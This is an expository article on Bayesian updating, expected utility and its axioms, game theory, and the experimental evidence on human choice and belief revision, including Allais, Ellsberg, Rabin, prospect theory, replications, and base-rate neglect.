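# Bayesian belief and expected utility as models of human and artificial agents: do they describe behaviour, and should they guide it?

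## What do the standard theories of rationality say?

According to the standard theory of rationality, a rational agent has degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, revises them by Bayes's rule when it gets new evidence, and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. An agent is anything that believes, wants and chooses, such as a person, a firm or perhaps a computer program. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces probability and decision theory back to the seventeenth century, and game theory, which covers agents whose choices affect one another, to the early twentieth. Economists use rational agents of this kind in many of their models of buyers and sellers, and AI researchers have adopted much of the same mathematics. People disagree about whether the theory describes real agents, human or artificial, and whether they should follow it.

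### Credences and Bayes's rule

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 (certainty that a claim is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). Credences that obey the laws of probability fit together in certain ways. The credence that it will rain and the credence that it won't must add up to 1, for instance. An agent also has conditional credences. P(H | E) is its credence in a hypothesis H on the supposition that some evidence E is true, and Bayes's rule gives its value:

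P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the credence in H before the evidence. The equation follows from the definition of conditional probability, and nobody disputes it. Bayesian updating is the further requirement that, after learning only E, an agent should adopt P(H | E) as its new credence in H.

Suppose that 1% of people have an illness, and that a test comes out positive for 90% of the ill and 9% of the healthy. Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill, and 9 of those test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, about 89 test positive too. So 9 of the roughly 98 people who test positive are ill, and someone who tests positive should have a credence of about 9.2% that she is ill. A positive result is ten times as likely if a person is ill as if she is healthy, so it multiplies the odds of illness by ten, from 1:99 to 10:99. A second positive result would multiply them by ten again and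 raise the credence to about 50%, provided that the errors of the two tests are unrelated.

### Expected utility

Whether to treat the illness depends on what is at stake as well as on the credence. A utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act a is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes o, each weighted by its probability given the act:

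EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

Suppose a treatment always cures an illness but lowers the person's utility by 5 units, through its price and side effects, whether or not she is ill. Leaving the illness untreated lowers her utility by 100. Before the test, she has a 1% chance of being ill, so the expected loss from going untreated is 1 unit and she should not take the treatment. After a positive result, that expected loss rises to about 9.2 units, so she should take it. Treatment becomes the better choice once her credence that she is ill exceeds 5%. Even after a positive result she is probably healthy, but treatment is still the right choice given what she knows.

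We can calculate the test's value in the same way. If she has the treatment only after a positive result, she loses 5 units in the 9.81% of cases where the result is positive and 100 units in the 0.1% where the test misses the illness, an expected loss of about 0.59 units. Without the test, her best option has an expected loss of 1 unit. She should therefore take the test if doing so loses her less than about 0.41 units.

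### Where the utilities come from

The example used the numbers 5 and 100 without deriving them. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive such numbers from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains the method with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can measure how close Bangkok comes to Cardiff by offering her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and varying the chances until she is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

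The method works only if her preferences hang together. Write A ≽ B for "the agent finds A at least as good as B", A ~ B for indifference, and pA + (1−p)C for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C may themselves be lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, in a common modern form, are these:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
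- Transitivity: the ranking has no cycles. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: some mixture of the best and the worst of three lotteries is exactly as good as the middle one. If A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a p between 0 and 1 (inclusive) such that pA + (1−p)C ~ B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. For every C and every p above 0 and up to 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.

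Continuity implies that a person would accept some small risk of death for ten dollars. People do accept such a risk when they cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, though the implication sounds wrong to many of them at first.

The representation theorem applies to an agent who ranks all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes and treats a lottery over lotteries as equal to the simple lottery with the same overall chances. Her preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B). In outline, the proof uses continuity to match each outcome with an equally good lottery between the best and worst outcomes. The chance of the best outcome in that lottery serves as the outcome's utility. By independence, one can replace every prize in a complicated lottery with its matching lottery without making the whole better or worse.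 This leaves a single overall chance of the best outcome, which equals the original lottery's expected utility. A higher chance is better, so the agent's ranking follows expected utility.

The utility function is unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit. If u fits, so does a × u + b for any positive a, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both fit the facts about temperature. One person's numbers therefore can't be compared with another's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, two people may both put Bangkok at 0.75 even though one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other considers it only the best of several bad options. An agent can also attach utility to fairness or to a stranger's health, so utility is not the same as money or self-interest.

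### Savage's derivation of probabilities

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework, the probabilities in each lottery are given. A mountaineer wondering whether the weather will hold has no such probabilities, or has statistics that may not apply that day. The statistician Leonard Savage addressed this kind of problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), following a 1926 sketch by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Savage started from states of the world, which the agent cannot control, and outcomes, which she cares about. An act is a function from states to outcomes. For example, going for a walk without an umbrella is the act that yields a wet walk if it rains and a very comfortable one if it does not.

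Credences are then derived from choices between bets. If someone can win the same prize by betting on heads or on tails, and she strictly prefers to bet on heads, she considers heads more likely. Savage made this a definition: she finds F at least as probable as E if she likes a bet on F at least as much as the same bet on E. For the definition to work, her preferences must meet several conditions. She must have a complete and transitive ranking of all acts. When comparing two acts, she must ignore the states in which they have the same outcome (the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence). Her ranking of outcomes must not depend on which state is actual, and the size of the prize must not change which event she would rather bet on. Savage added two more technical conditions. She must prefer some options to others, and she must be able to divide the states into events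 as improbable as one likes, for example by imagining a long series of coin tosses.

Savage proved that an agent who meets all of these has preferences that fit exactly one probability function P, together with a utility function u that is again unique up to zero and unit. She ranks every act f by

U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s))

where s runs over the states. The result is strong, and so are its requirements. If lemonade is better on hot days, the outcome has to be "lemonade in hot weather", or the value of the outcome would depend on the state. But the agent must rank every function from states to outcomes, including the one that delivers lemonade in hot weather on a cold day. Savage himself wanted to apply the theory only to limited problems, which he called small worlds. Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher, later built a version without such impossible acts, and lost uniqueness. In his theory two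 probability functions can fit the same preferences and yet disagree about which of two claims is the more probable.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's both derive numbers from an agent's preferences. Neither has a premise about what goes on in the agent's head, so neither can establish that she has those credences and utilities, let alone that she multiplies and adds them. She is an as-if maximiser, meaning that her choices can be represented as maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, compare her to a cash machine, which can be represented as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Savage's theorem would still assign Holmes his old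 probabilities and utilities, which no longer match what he believes and desires.

Expected utility theory concerns which act an agent chooses, not how she arrives at it. *Bounded Rationality*, a textbook chapter on the theory's limits, gives this reply to the common complaint that nobody has time to calculate the expected utility of everything she might do. For example, someone can get to the right place to catch a ball by keeping it at a steady angle in her view, without computing its path. If calculation takes effort, stopping to calculate will often have a lower expected utility than simply acting.

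### Description, norm and advice

People can use Bayesian belief and expected utility to predict what agents do, to set a standard for what they ought to do, or to help a particular person decide. The first use is descriptive and the second is normative. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky (1988), in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, reserved "prescriptive" for the third, advice to real people who make mistakes and cannot make up their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* makes similar distinctions and illustrates them with arithmetic. Peano's axioms are the standard for correct sums, but they do not describe how anyone adds, and a good curriculum for children does not resemble them.

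Different evidence bears on the theory as a description of behaviour and as a guide to it. The description is in doubt if people make choices that no credences and utilities could produce, if they do so too regularly for the choices to be slips, and if a rival theory predicts the choices better. Meacham and Weisberg insist on the comparison with rivals because almost any theory is approximately true by a loose enough standard. Psychologists and economists have reported such choices since the 1950s, but a defender can nearly always reconcile them with the theory by redescribing the outcomes. For example, many people would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although both trips save $10. Perhaps they enjoy a steep discount, in which case both choices maximise expected utility. If any impulse can be counted as part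 of utility in this way, no behaviour could count against the theory, so a fair test has to specify the outcomes beforehand.

Violations by themselves don't refute the normative theory, any more than wrong sums refute arithmetic. A critic needs an argument against one of the axioms, or a case in which someone knowingly violates it and, on reflection, has no reason to change her mind. Defenders need arguments too, such as the one that intransitive preferences expose an agent to certain loss. Meacham and Weisberg argue that the representation theorems don't supply such arguments. If "credence" and "utility" just mean the numbers that a theorem assigns, every agent who has them automatically maximises expected utility, so the theory has nothing to recommend. If the words mean real beliefs and desires, the theorem doesn't connect them with choice. This seems right, and it means that the norm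 must be judged by the case for the axioms and by its verdicts on examples, much as norms are in ethics.

Advice is good if people choose better with it than without it, by their own standards and after accounting for the effort it takes. Bell and colleagues imagine a Ms Jones with lung cancer. Under treatment A, 10 patients in 100 die during the treatment and 38 are alive after five years; under treatment B, nobody dies during the treatment but only 26 are alive after five years. Her adviser finds that the two sets of outcomes match for 78 patients in 100, and by independence she can ignore those. Among the other 22, A leads to death during the treatment for 10 and at least five years of life for 12, while B gives 21 of them between one and five years and the last one less than a year. The adviser then simplifies the choice in B's favour and asks whether she would give up a certain one to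 five years for an even chance of immediate death or more than five years. She would, so the adviser recommends A. But Jones may ask whether she will learn how she would have fared under B, because she would feel regret if B would have been better. The simplified problem leaves out this regret, which matters to her, so the advice can fail her even if independence is a sound norm.

### Games

Game theory covers cases where one agent's best choice depends on what others choose. A game consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The payoffs are utilities, so they already include any concern the players have for each other.

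A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The strategies s₁*, …, sₙ* form an equilibrium if, for every player i and every available strategy sᵢ, uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ*), where uᵢ is player i's expected utility and s₋ᵢ* is the other players' equilibrium strategies. Each player maximises expected utility given correct beliefs about the others' strategies. In many games, individual rationality doesn't guarantee that these beliefs are correct, so their correctness is an extra assumption.

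The prisoner's dilemma does not need that assumption. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the row player:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Row defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for Row either way, and by symmetry for Column, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Each player then gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Better information about Column would not change Row's choice. If Row has credence q that Column will cooperate, the expected utility of cooperating is 3q and that of defecting is 3q + 1, so defecting is better by one unit whatever q is,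 as long as q does not depend on what Row decides.

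## Do people choose as expected utility theory predicts?

Expected utility theory rules out certain combinations of choices whatever the chooser's utilities are, so experimenters can test it without measuring utilities. They offer people two choices and count how many pick a combination that no utility function fits. Many people do, and most of them depart from the theory in the same direction. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) reported in *Advances in Prospect Theory* a general agreement that the theory does not adequately describe individual choice. Researchers still disagree about how badly it describes choices outside the problems designed to expose its failures, and about why people depart from it.

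### The Allais problem

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known of these tests in 1953. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 72 people a version with smaller prizes in 1979. The amounts are in Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical Israeli family earned about 3,000 a month. It helps to imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| | Tickets 1–33 | Tickets 34–99 | Ticket 100 | Chosen by |
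|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,500 | 2,400 | 0 | 18% |
| B | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 82% |
| C | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 83% |
| D | 2,400 | 0 | 2,400 | 17% |

Each person chose between A and B and, in a separate problem, between C and D. Most took B and C. If we set the utility of winning nothing at 0, these two preferences require:

B over A: u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400), so 0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500)

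C over D: 0.33u(2,500) > 0.34u(2,400)

The two lines contradict each other, so no utility function fits the majority pattern, however risk-averse the person is. The pattern violates the independence axiom. In the table, A and B give the same prize as each other on tickets 34–99, and so do C and D. Without that column the two choices are identical, so under independence it should make no difference. Carelessness is a poor explanation, because careless answers would pull both splits towards 50–50. They would not normally turn an 82% majority into a 17% minority.

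People might misunderstand stated percentages, or they might choose B because they would regret ending up with ticket 100 after choosing A. Tversky and Kahneman tested both explanations on 156 money managers, with prizes that depended on the change in the Dow Jones index by the next day's close. In the first problem, one option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more than 35. The second problem was the same except that both options paid nothing if the index rose by less than 30 points.

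In the first problem 68% took the certain $25,000, in the second 77% took the chance of $75,000, and 53% did both. These figures imply that only 8% made the opposite switch, so 39% chose as the theory requires. The managers were given no probabilities, so switching violated Savage's sure-thing principle directly. Regret doesn't explain the switch. In each problem the two options pay the same if the rise is below 30 points, so a person who compares them event by event, and feels regret where the other would have paid more, should choose the same way in both problems. Stanford students showed the same pattern when they chose between bets on a football game, with stakes of $10 and $30 that the researchers actually paid to one student in ten. Whether such choices are also irrational depends on the case for independence.

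### Ellsberg's urn

The Allais choices cast doubt on how the theory combines probabilities with utilities. In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that cast doubt on whether probabilities can describe people's beliefs. One urn holds equal numbers of red and green balls. A second holds red and green balls in unknown proportions. You win a prize if you draw a ball of the colour you bet on. Most people would rather draw from the first urn, whether they are betting on red or on green.

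Since there is only one prize, only a person's credences determine which bet has the higher expected utility. Let r be her credence that a ball from the second urn is red. Her first preference implies that r is below 1/2, and her second that 1 − r is below 1/2. No number satisfies both. A suspicion that someone has filled the second urn with green balls would explain her first preference but not her second, because it should make her keen to bet on green from that urn.

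This preference is usually called ambiguity aversion, where ambiguity means uncertainty with unknown probabilities. The name is slightly too broad, because Tversky and Kahneman cite later evidence that people often prefer a bet in their own area of competence to a bet on a chance device, even when they think both are equally likely to pay. A football fan may prefer to bet on a match, although its odds are vague and the device's are clear. So people care about the source of their uncertainty, whereas in Savage's theory only the credence and the prize should count. Whether it is reasonable to have no single credence about the second urn is a normative question.

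### Small bets and large ones

Economists usually explain caution by diminishing marginal utility, the idea that an extra dollar is worth less to someone the richer she is. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that this cannot explain caution about small sums. Suppose that, at every level of wealth, a person refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. Her refusal means that the next $110 is worth no more to her than the last $100. Because each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, the dollar at the top of this $210 range is worth at most 10/11 as much as the dollar at the bottom. So the value of a dollar falls by at least an eleventh every time her wealth rises by $210.

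This decline is extremely fast. If we measure value in units of what a dollar is worth to her now, the next $210 is worth at most 210 units, the $210 after that at most 10/11 as much, and so on. The infinite series sums to 210 × 11 = 2,310 units, so no prize can be worth more than that to her. Each $210 she loses is worth at least 1.1 times as much to her as the $210 before, so a loss of $1,680, which is eight such steps, takes away at least 2,400 units. She must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or gaining any sum, however large.

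Rabin's own bounds are tighter. Collins's *Anomalies in expected utility theory* points out that she would also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $1 billion. The argument doesn't require her to refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. Rabin calculates that someone who refuses it whenever she has less than $300,000 will, at $290,000, refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million.

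Nobody behaves like this, but many people refuse small favourable bets, including some who could easily afford to lose. Collins reports that 71% of a group of one bank's private wealth clients turned down such a bet, although the group's median wealth was above $10 million.

Rabin's argument depends on attaching utility to total wealth, because it combines refusals of the small bet at different levels of wealth to infer the shape of a single utility curve. The axioms don't require this. A defender can attach utilities to gains and losses instead, and then we can infer only the shape of the curve near zero from a refusal of the small bet. This avoids Rabin's conclusion, but the serious drawback is that the same final wealth can now have different utilities depending on what the person takes as her starting point.

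Kahneman and Tversky had already found people choosing this way. They told one group to imagine that they had received 1,000 pounds and could now have another 500 for certain or an even chance of another 1,000. In this group, 84% took the certain 500. They told a second group to imagine that they had received 2,000 and had to accept a certain loss of 500 or an even chance of losing 1,000. In this group, 69% gambled. Both groups were choosing between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with 1,000 or 2,000.

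### Prospect theory

Prospect theory is Kahneman and Tversky's rival account, which they published in 1979 and revised in 1992. It keeps the idea that people add up weighted values and changes both the values and the weights. Values attach to gains and losses, measured from a reference point that is usually the person's current position:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

Exponents below 1 make people less sensitive to changes further from the reference point, so the step from $100 to $200 matters more than the step from $1,100 to $1,200. If λ is above 1, losses count for more than gains of the same size, which is known as loss aversion. Decision weights replace the probabilities. For a single possible gain with probability p, the weight is

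w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and the weight for losses has the same form with a separate parameter δ. If γ is 1, w(p) is simply p. If it is somewhat lower, the curve is steep near 0 and near 1 and shallow in between, so that small probabilities count for too much and moderate and large ones for too little. When a gamble has several possible gains, the weight of each is w(the chance of getting at least that much) minus w(the chance of getting more). This rule was the main change in 1992. The 1979 version transformed each probability separately, which could make a gamble look better than another that was superior in every respect.

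To estimate the parameters, Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between gambles and certain sums, over three sessions. The median estimates were 0.88 for both exponents, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. The sums that the median student found as good as a gamble for $100 show what these numbers mean:

| | 5% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| of winning $100 | +$14 | +$78 |
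| of losing $100 | −$8 | −$84 |

She values a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14, almost three times its average payoff, but would sell a 95% chance for $78. She would pay $8 to avoid a 5% risk of losing $100, but would take a 95% risk of losing $100 rather than accept a certain loss of $90. Of the 25 students, 22 showed this fourfold pattern, which could explain why the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance.

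The median estimates also predict the common choices in the Allais problem, B over A and C over D. Between A and B, ticket 100 raises the chance of winning something from 99% to 100%, which adds about 0.09 to the weight on winning. Between C and D, it raises the chance from 33% to 34%, which adds about 0.005. The estimates also avoid the problem with Rabin's bets. A person with the median parameters refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, but she accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 once the possible gain exceeds about $2,700.

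Prospect theory fits people's choices better than expected utility theory partly just because it has more free parameters. It also lacks a theory of framing, as Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge. Its equations take a reference point and a description of the options as given, and don't explain how people settle on them.

### Replications and larger samples

Most of the original experiments were small. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave 17 of the 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies. The pooled answers favoured the same option as in 1979 for 15 of the 16 problems that had originally shown a clear preference. Prospect theory depends mostly on contrasts between pairs of problems, as in the Allais case, and 12 of 13 contrasts replicated, ten of them in every country.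 The reflection effect, the tendency to switch from avoiding risk with gains to seeking it with losses, replicated less well, and one of the contrasts that test it appeared in only 16% of countries. Most effects were also smaller than in 1979.

Ruggeri and colleagues report that prospect theory could account for 91% of the answers to these pairs and expected utility theory for 44%. The comparison favours prospect theory, because of the four possible combinations of answers to each pair, expected utility permits two and prospect theory permits those two and one more. If people answered at random, expected utility would account for 50% of the answers and prospect theory for 75%. Expected utility still did worse than it would have done with random answers, which is strong evidence against it, but Kahneman and Tversky chose the problems because they expected it to fail on them.

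A sample of problems that nobody selected for this purpose gives a different impression. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, over 30 times as many as the largest earlier data set. They then let neural networks find the best version of each theory. For expected utility, for example, a network could learn any utility function but had to weight utilities by the true probabilities. The researchers trained each model on about 9,000 pairs and tested it on about 1,000 others, scoring how often it picked the option that most people had chosen:

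| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | 82.33% |
| Mixture of both | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% |

Expected utility scores less than one percentage point below prospect theory here, and less than four below an unconstrained network. That network can learn any pattern in the choices, so its score roughly estimates how well any theory could do. The network trained on prospect theory learned to overweight low probabilities much less than earlier studies had suggested.

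Expected utility succeeded in this test, but in a version that already includes much of prospect theory. Its utilities attach to payoffs and fall more steeply for losses than they rise for gains, and Rabin's argument does not rule out this version. The participants also worked online, and their choices were noisier than those in comparable laboratory data. Even when one gamble was clearly better, choices tended towards an even split between the two. Such noise makes every theory look worse and can obscure the differences between them.

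The mixture model gives some idea of where expected utility works. It switches between two utility functions, one of them loss-averse, and between two weighting functions, one of which leaves probabilities unchanged. The choice of functions depends on the pair of gambles, especially their best and worst outcomes and the number of losses. Tversky and Kahneman had drawn a compatible conclusion from earlier experiments, that departures from expected utility are largest when some outcome is nearly certain or nearly impossible. The theory is a decent approximation when all the outcomes have middling probabilities, and it is least reliable for choices involving insurance, lotteries and rare disasters.

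The best predictions came from models in which a gamble's value depends on the alternative. This counts against both expected utility theory and prospect theory, which value each gamble independently of the alternative. If the alternative can change a gamble's value, people's choices need not be transitive.

### Tastes or mistakes?

Someone who pays $14 for a 5% chance of $100 might like long shots, or might find it hard to work out what the chance is worth to her. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tried to separate these explanations by removing the risk. Participants valued lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and their "mirrors". The mirror of that lottery pays 10% of $25, or $2.50, for certain. Oprea described the mirrors in the same piecemeal way as the lotteries, so that valuing them took similar work. Attitudes to risk are irrelevant to a guaranteed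 payment, so anyone who values this one at more or less than $2.50 has made a mistake.

Participants made such mistakes, and their mistakes followed the pattern that prospect theory describes. They overvalued mirrors of small chances and undervalued mirrors of large ones, often by as much as they did with real lotteries. They also showed something like loss aversion when they had nothing to lose. Those who erred most on the mirrors also departed most from expected value on the lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour that prospect theory describes comes from the difficulty of the task.

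Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed Oprea's data and attributed his results to a confusing design. Three quarters of the participants had answered at least one comprehension question wrongly, and this group preferred clearly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. In the remaining quarter, the similarity between how people valued lotteries and mirrors largely vanished, because most of them valued the mirrors correctly. Oprea replied that his findings still hold in that quarter when measured by the mean. He argued that the median does not show them because the remaining errors are skewed in the direction prospect theory predicts. He also thought his critics had overestimated how many people were confused.

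Both sides accept that many participants valued mirrors, which pay a certain amount, as if they were lotteries. They disagree about whether these people found the valuation hard or hadn't understood what they would be paid. If they hadn't understood, their errors would tell us little about ordinary lotteries, which are much more familiar than mirrors. But even if Oprea is right, prospect theory still describes how people value lotteries. Its parameters would need a different interpretation, because a weight that comes from miscalculation may disappear when the calculation becomes easier, while one that reflects a taste should not.

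Theories of noisy coding explain how difficulty could produce these errors. Suppose a person has only a blurred impression of a probability and sensibly combines it with her expectations about probabilities in general. If she gives the impression a weight of 0.8 and expects probabilities of around 40%, she will treat a 5% chance as 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%, and a 95% chance as 84%. She overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones, much as in prospect theory, even though she has no liking for long shots. The distortion grows as her impression gets blurrier. The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber tested this in 2023 by asking people how sure they were of their own valuations, a measure they call cognitive uncertainty. The valuations of people who were less sure responded less to changes in the probabilities.

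Random error can also be mistaken for a preference. If a gamble is so good that nearly everyone would take it on reflection, most mistakes will be refusals, and the group will look more cautious than it is. *Analyzing the Impact of Choice Complexity on Risky Choices*, a conference abstract from 2025, describes three experiments that made lotteries harder to assess by complicating the probabilities, the outcomes or the number of outcomes. Complexity affected how long people took, how consistently they chose, how much risk they accepted and how heavily they weighted rare outcomes. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's study were also inconsistent, with an average correlation of only 0.55 between their valuations of the same gamble in two sessions.

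So the measured weights are probably partly mistakes, though how large a part is unsettled. Simple noise can't produce the reversal in the Allais problem, for the reason given earlier, so a noise theory has to include something like the pull towards prior expectations to explain it. Whether that pull is a sensible use of limited attention is a separate question.

### Consistency with some utility function

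Economists also use a less demanding test than checking the axioms of expected utility. They check whether a person's purchases could maximise any utility function at all. Suppose that one ticket pays out if a coin lands heads, and another pays the same amount if it lands tails. On Monday a heads ticket costs $2 and a tails ticket $1, and someone spends $9 on four heads tickets and one tails ticket. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she spends $9 on one heads ticket and four tails tickets. Tuesday's bundle would have cost only $6 on Monday, so her choice on Monday reveals a preference for Monday's bundle. But Monday's bundle would also have cost only $6 on Tuesday, so her choice on Tuesday reveals the opposite preference. No utility function that increases with the number of tickets fits both purchases.

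The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out all cycles of this kind, however many purchases they involve. A bundle x bought at prices p is revealed preferred to y if p·x ≥ p·y, and strictly revealed preferred if p·x > p·y. GARP requires that if a chain of revealed preferences leads from x to y, y is not strictly revealed preferred to x. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases fits some increasing utility function if and only if it satisfies GARP.

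Few people pass perfectly, so researchers measure how badly they fail. To calculate Afriat's efficiency index, we count x as preferred to y only if y would have cost no more than a fraction e of what she spent on x. The index is the largest e, up to 1, at which the cycles disappear. In the example it is 6/9, or about 0.67, as if she had wasted a third of her money. In an experiment published in 2014 by the economists Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman, more than 1,000 Dutch adults each made 25 choices of this general kind, and their average score was 0.88. Most people are therefore roughly consistent, with lapses equivalent on average to wasting about an eighth of their budget.

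A high score is weak evidence for expected utility, because GARP does not require independence. Someone who always spends her whole budget on heads tickets gets a perfect score of 1, even if tails tickets are much cheaper and she knows the coin is fair. Someone who weights probabilities as prospect theory describes can also get a perfect score.

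## Do people revise their beliefs as Bayes's rule requires?

In experiments on belief, people have to work out probabilities that most experiments on risky choice would give them. The best known is the cab problem, which Kahneman and Tversky devised in 1972. In a city where 85% of the cabs are blue and 15% are green, a cab hits someone one night and drives off. A witness identifies it as green. The court tests her in similar light and finds that she names each colour correctly 80% of the time. Participants have to say how likely it is that the cab was green.

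Out of 1,000 cabs in the same proportions, the witness would call 120 of the 150 green ones green, and also 170 of the 850 blue ones. So 120 of the 290 cabs she calls green are green, which is about 41%, and the cab was probably blue. Benjamin (2018) reviewed decades of such experiments in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*. He reports that only about 10% of the high-school graduates tested by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel came close to the right answer. The most common answer, given by 36% of them, was 80%, which is the witness's accuracy and would be correct only if the two colours were equally common. Other researchers found much the same with 99% blue cabs and 1% green, where the correct answer is about 4%.

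### Base-rate neglect and conservatism

A base rate is how common something is in a population, and giving it too little weight is called base-rate neglect. People who make this error usually understand the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky told one group that they had picked a person at random from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and another group that there were 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. With no further information, people gave the base rate as their answer. Other participants read short character sketches, one of them about a man who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Their average credence that the person was an engineer was 55% in the first group and 50% in the second. Bayes's rule requires the odds in the first group to be 5.4 times those in the second, however informative the sketches are, but they were only 1.2 times as high.

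People give base rates more weight when they seem relevant to the case. In the cab problem, people neglected the base rate much less often when told that blue cabs were involved in 85% of the city's cab accidents, which suggests that blue cabs' drivers are careless. Neglect largely disappeared when the witness had not seen the cab but had heard an intercom in it, and people were told that 80% of green cabs and 20% of blue cabs have intercoms. The correct answer is 41% in all three versions.

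Ward Edwards, the psychologist who started this line of research in the 1960s, had found what looks like the opposite error. Suppose two urns each hold millions of poker chips, 70% red and 30% blue in one, and 70% blue and 30% red in the other. Someone picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue ones. Each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red urn by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so the four extra red chips multiply the odds by (7/3)⁴, or about 30. The odds started even, so the credence in the mostly red urn should now be 97%. Most people say 70% or 80%. Edwards called this conservatism, and many later writers call it underinference.

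So the evidence moves people too far in the cab problem and not far enough in the urn problem. The economist David Grether introduced a formula that covers both:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^d

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. It is 4 in the cab problem and about 30 in the urn problem. Under Bayes's rule, the exponents c and d are both 1. A c below 1 means that the person gives too little weight to the evidence, and a d below 1 means the same for the prior. Benjamin pooled 16 papers and found that both exponents are well below 1. In the experiments that paid people for accuracy, c was about 0.38 overall and d about 0.43. For a single piece of evidence, c was 0.86, but this is based on only seven problems.

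With these values the formula gives 78% for the urns, where the prior odds are even and d makes no difference. For the cab it gives 61%, which is too high because the neglected prior favoured the opposite conclusion. The two findings are therefore consistent, since a person who underweights both the prior and the evidence will revise too much when the evidence contradicts a strong prior and too little when the prior is neutral.

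People can even revise their beliefs in the wrong direction. The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky gave people a 90% prior for one hypothesis and then a sample of ten observations, six of which supported it. Their credence should have risen to 95%, but the median answer was 70%. People discounted the prior so much that their confidence fell, even though the sample favoured the hypothesis.

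The exponent c also falls as the evidence gets stronger. Kahneman and Tversky described two decks of cards, one with two thirds of its cards marked *a* and the other with one third, and asked three groups about samples of different sizes:

| Sample | Correct credence | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 *a*, 2 *b* | 80% | 68% |
| 8 *a*, 4 *b* | 94% | 70% |
| 40 *a*, 20 *b* | 99.9999% | 70% |

The strength of this evidence depends on the difference between the two counts, but people responded to the proportion, which was always two thirds. In later experiments, people gave sample size some weight, though too little.

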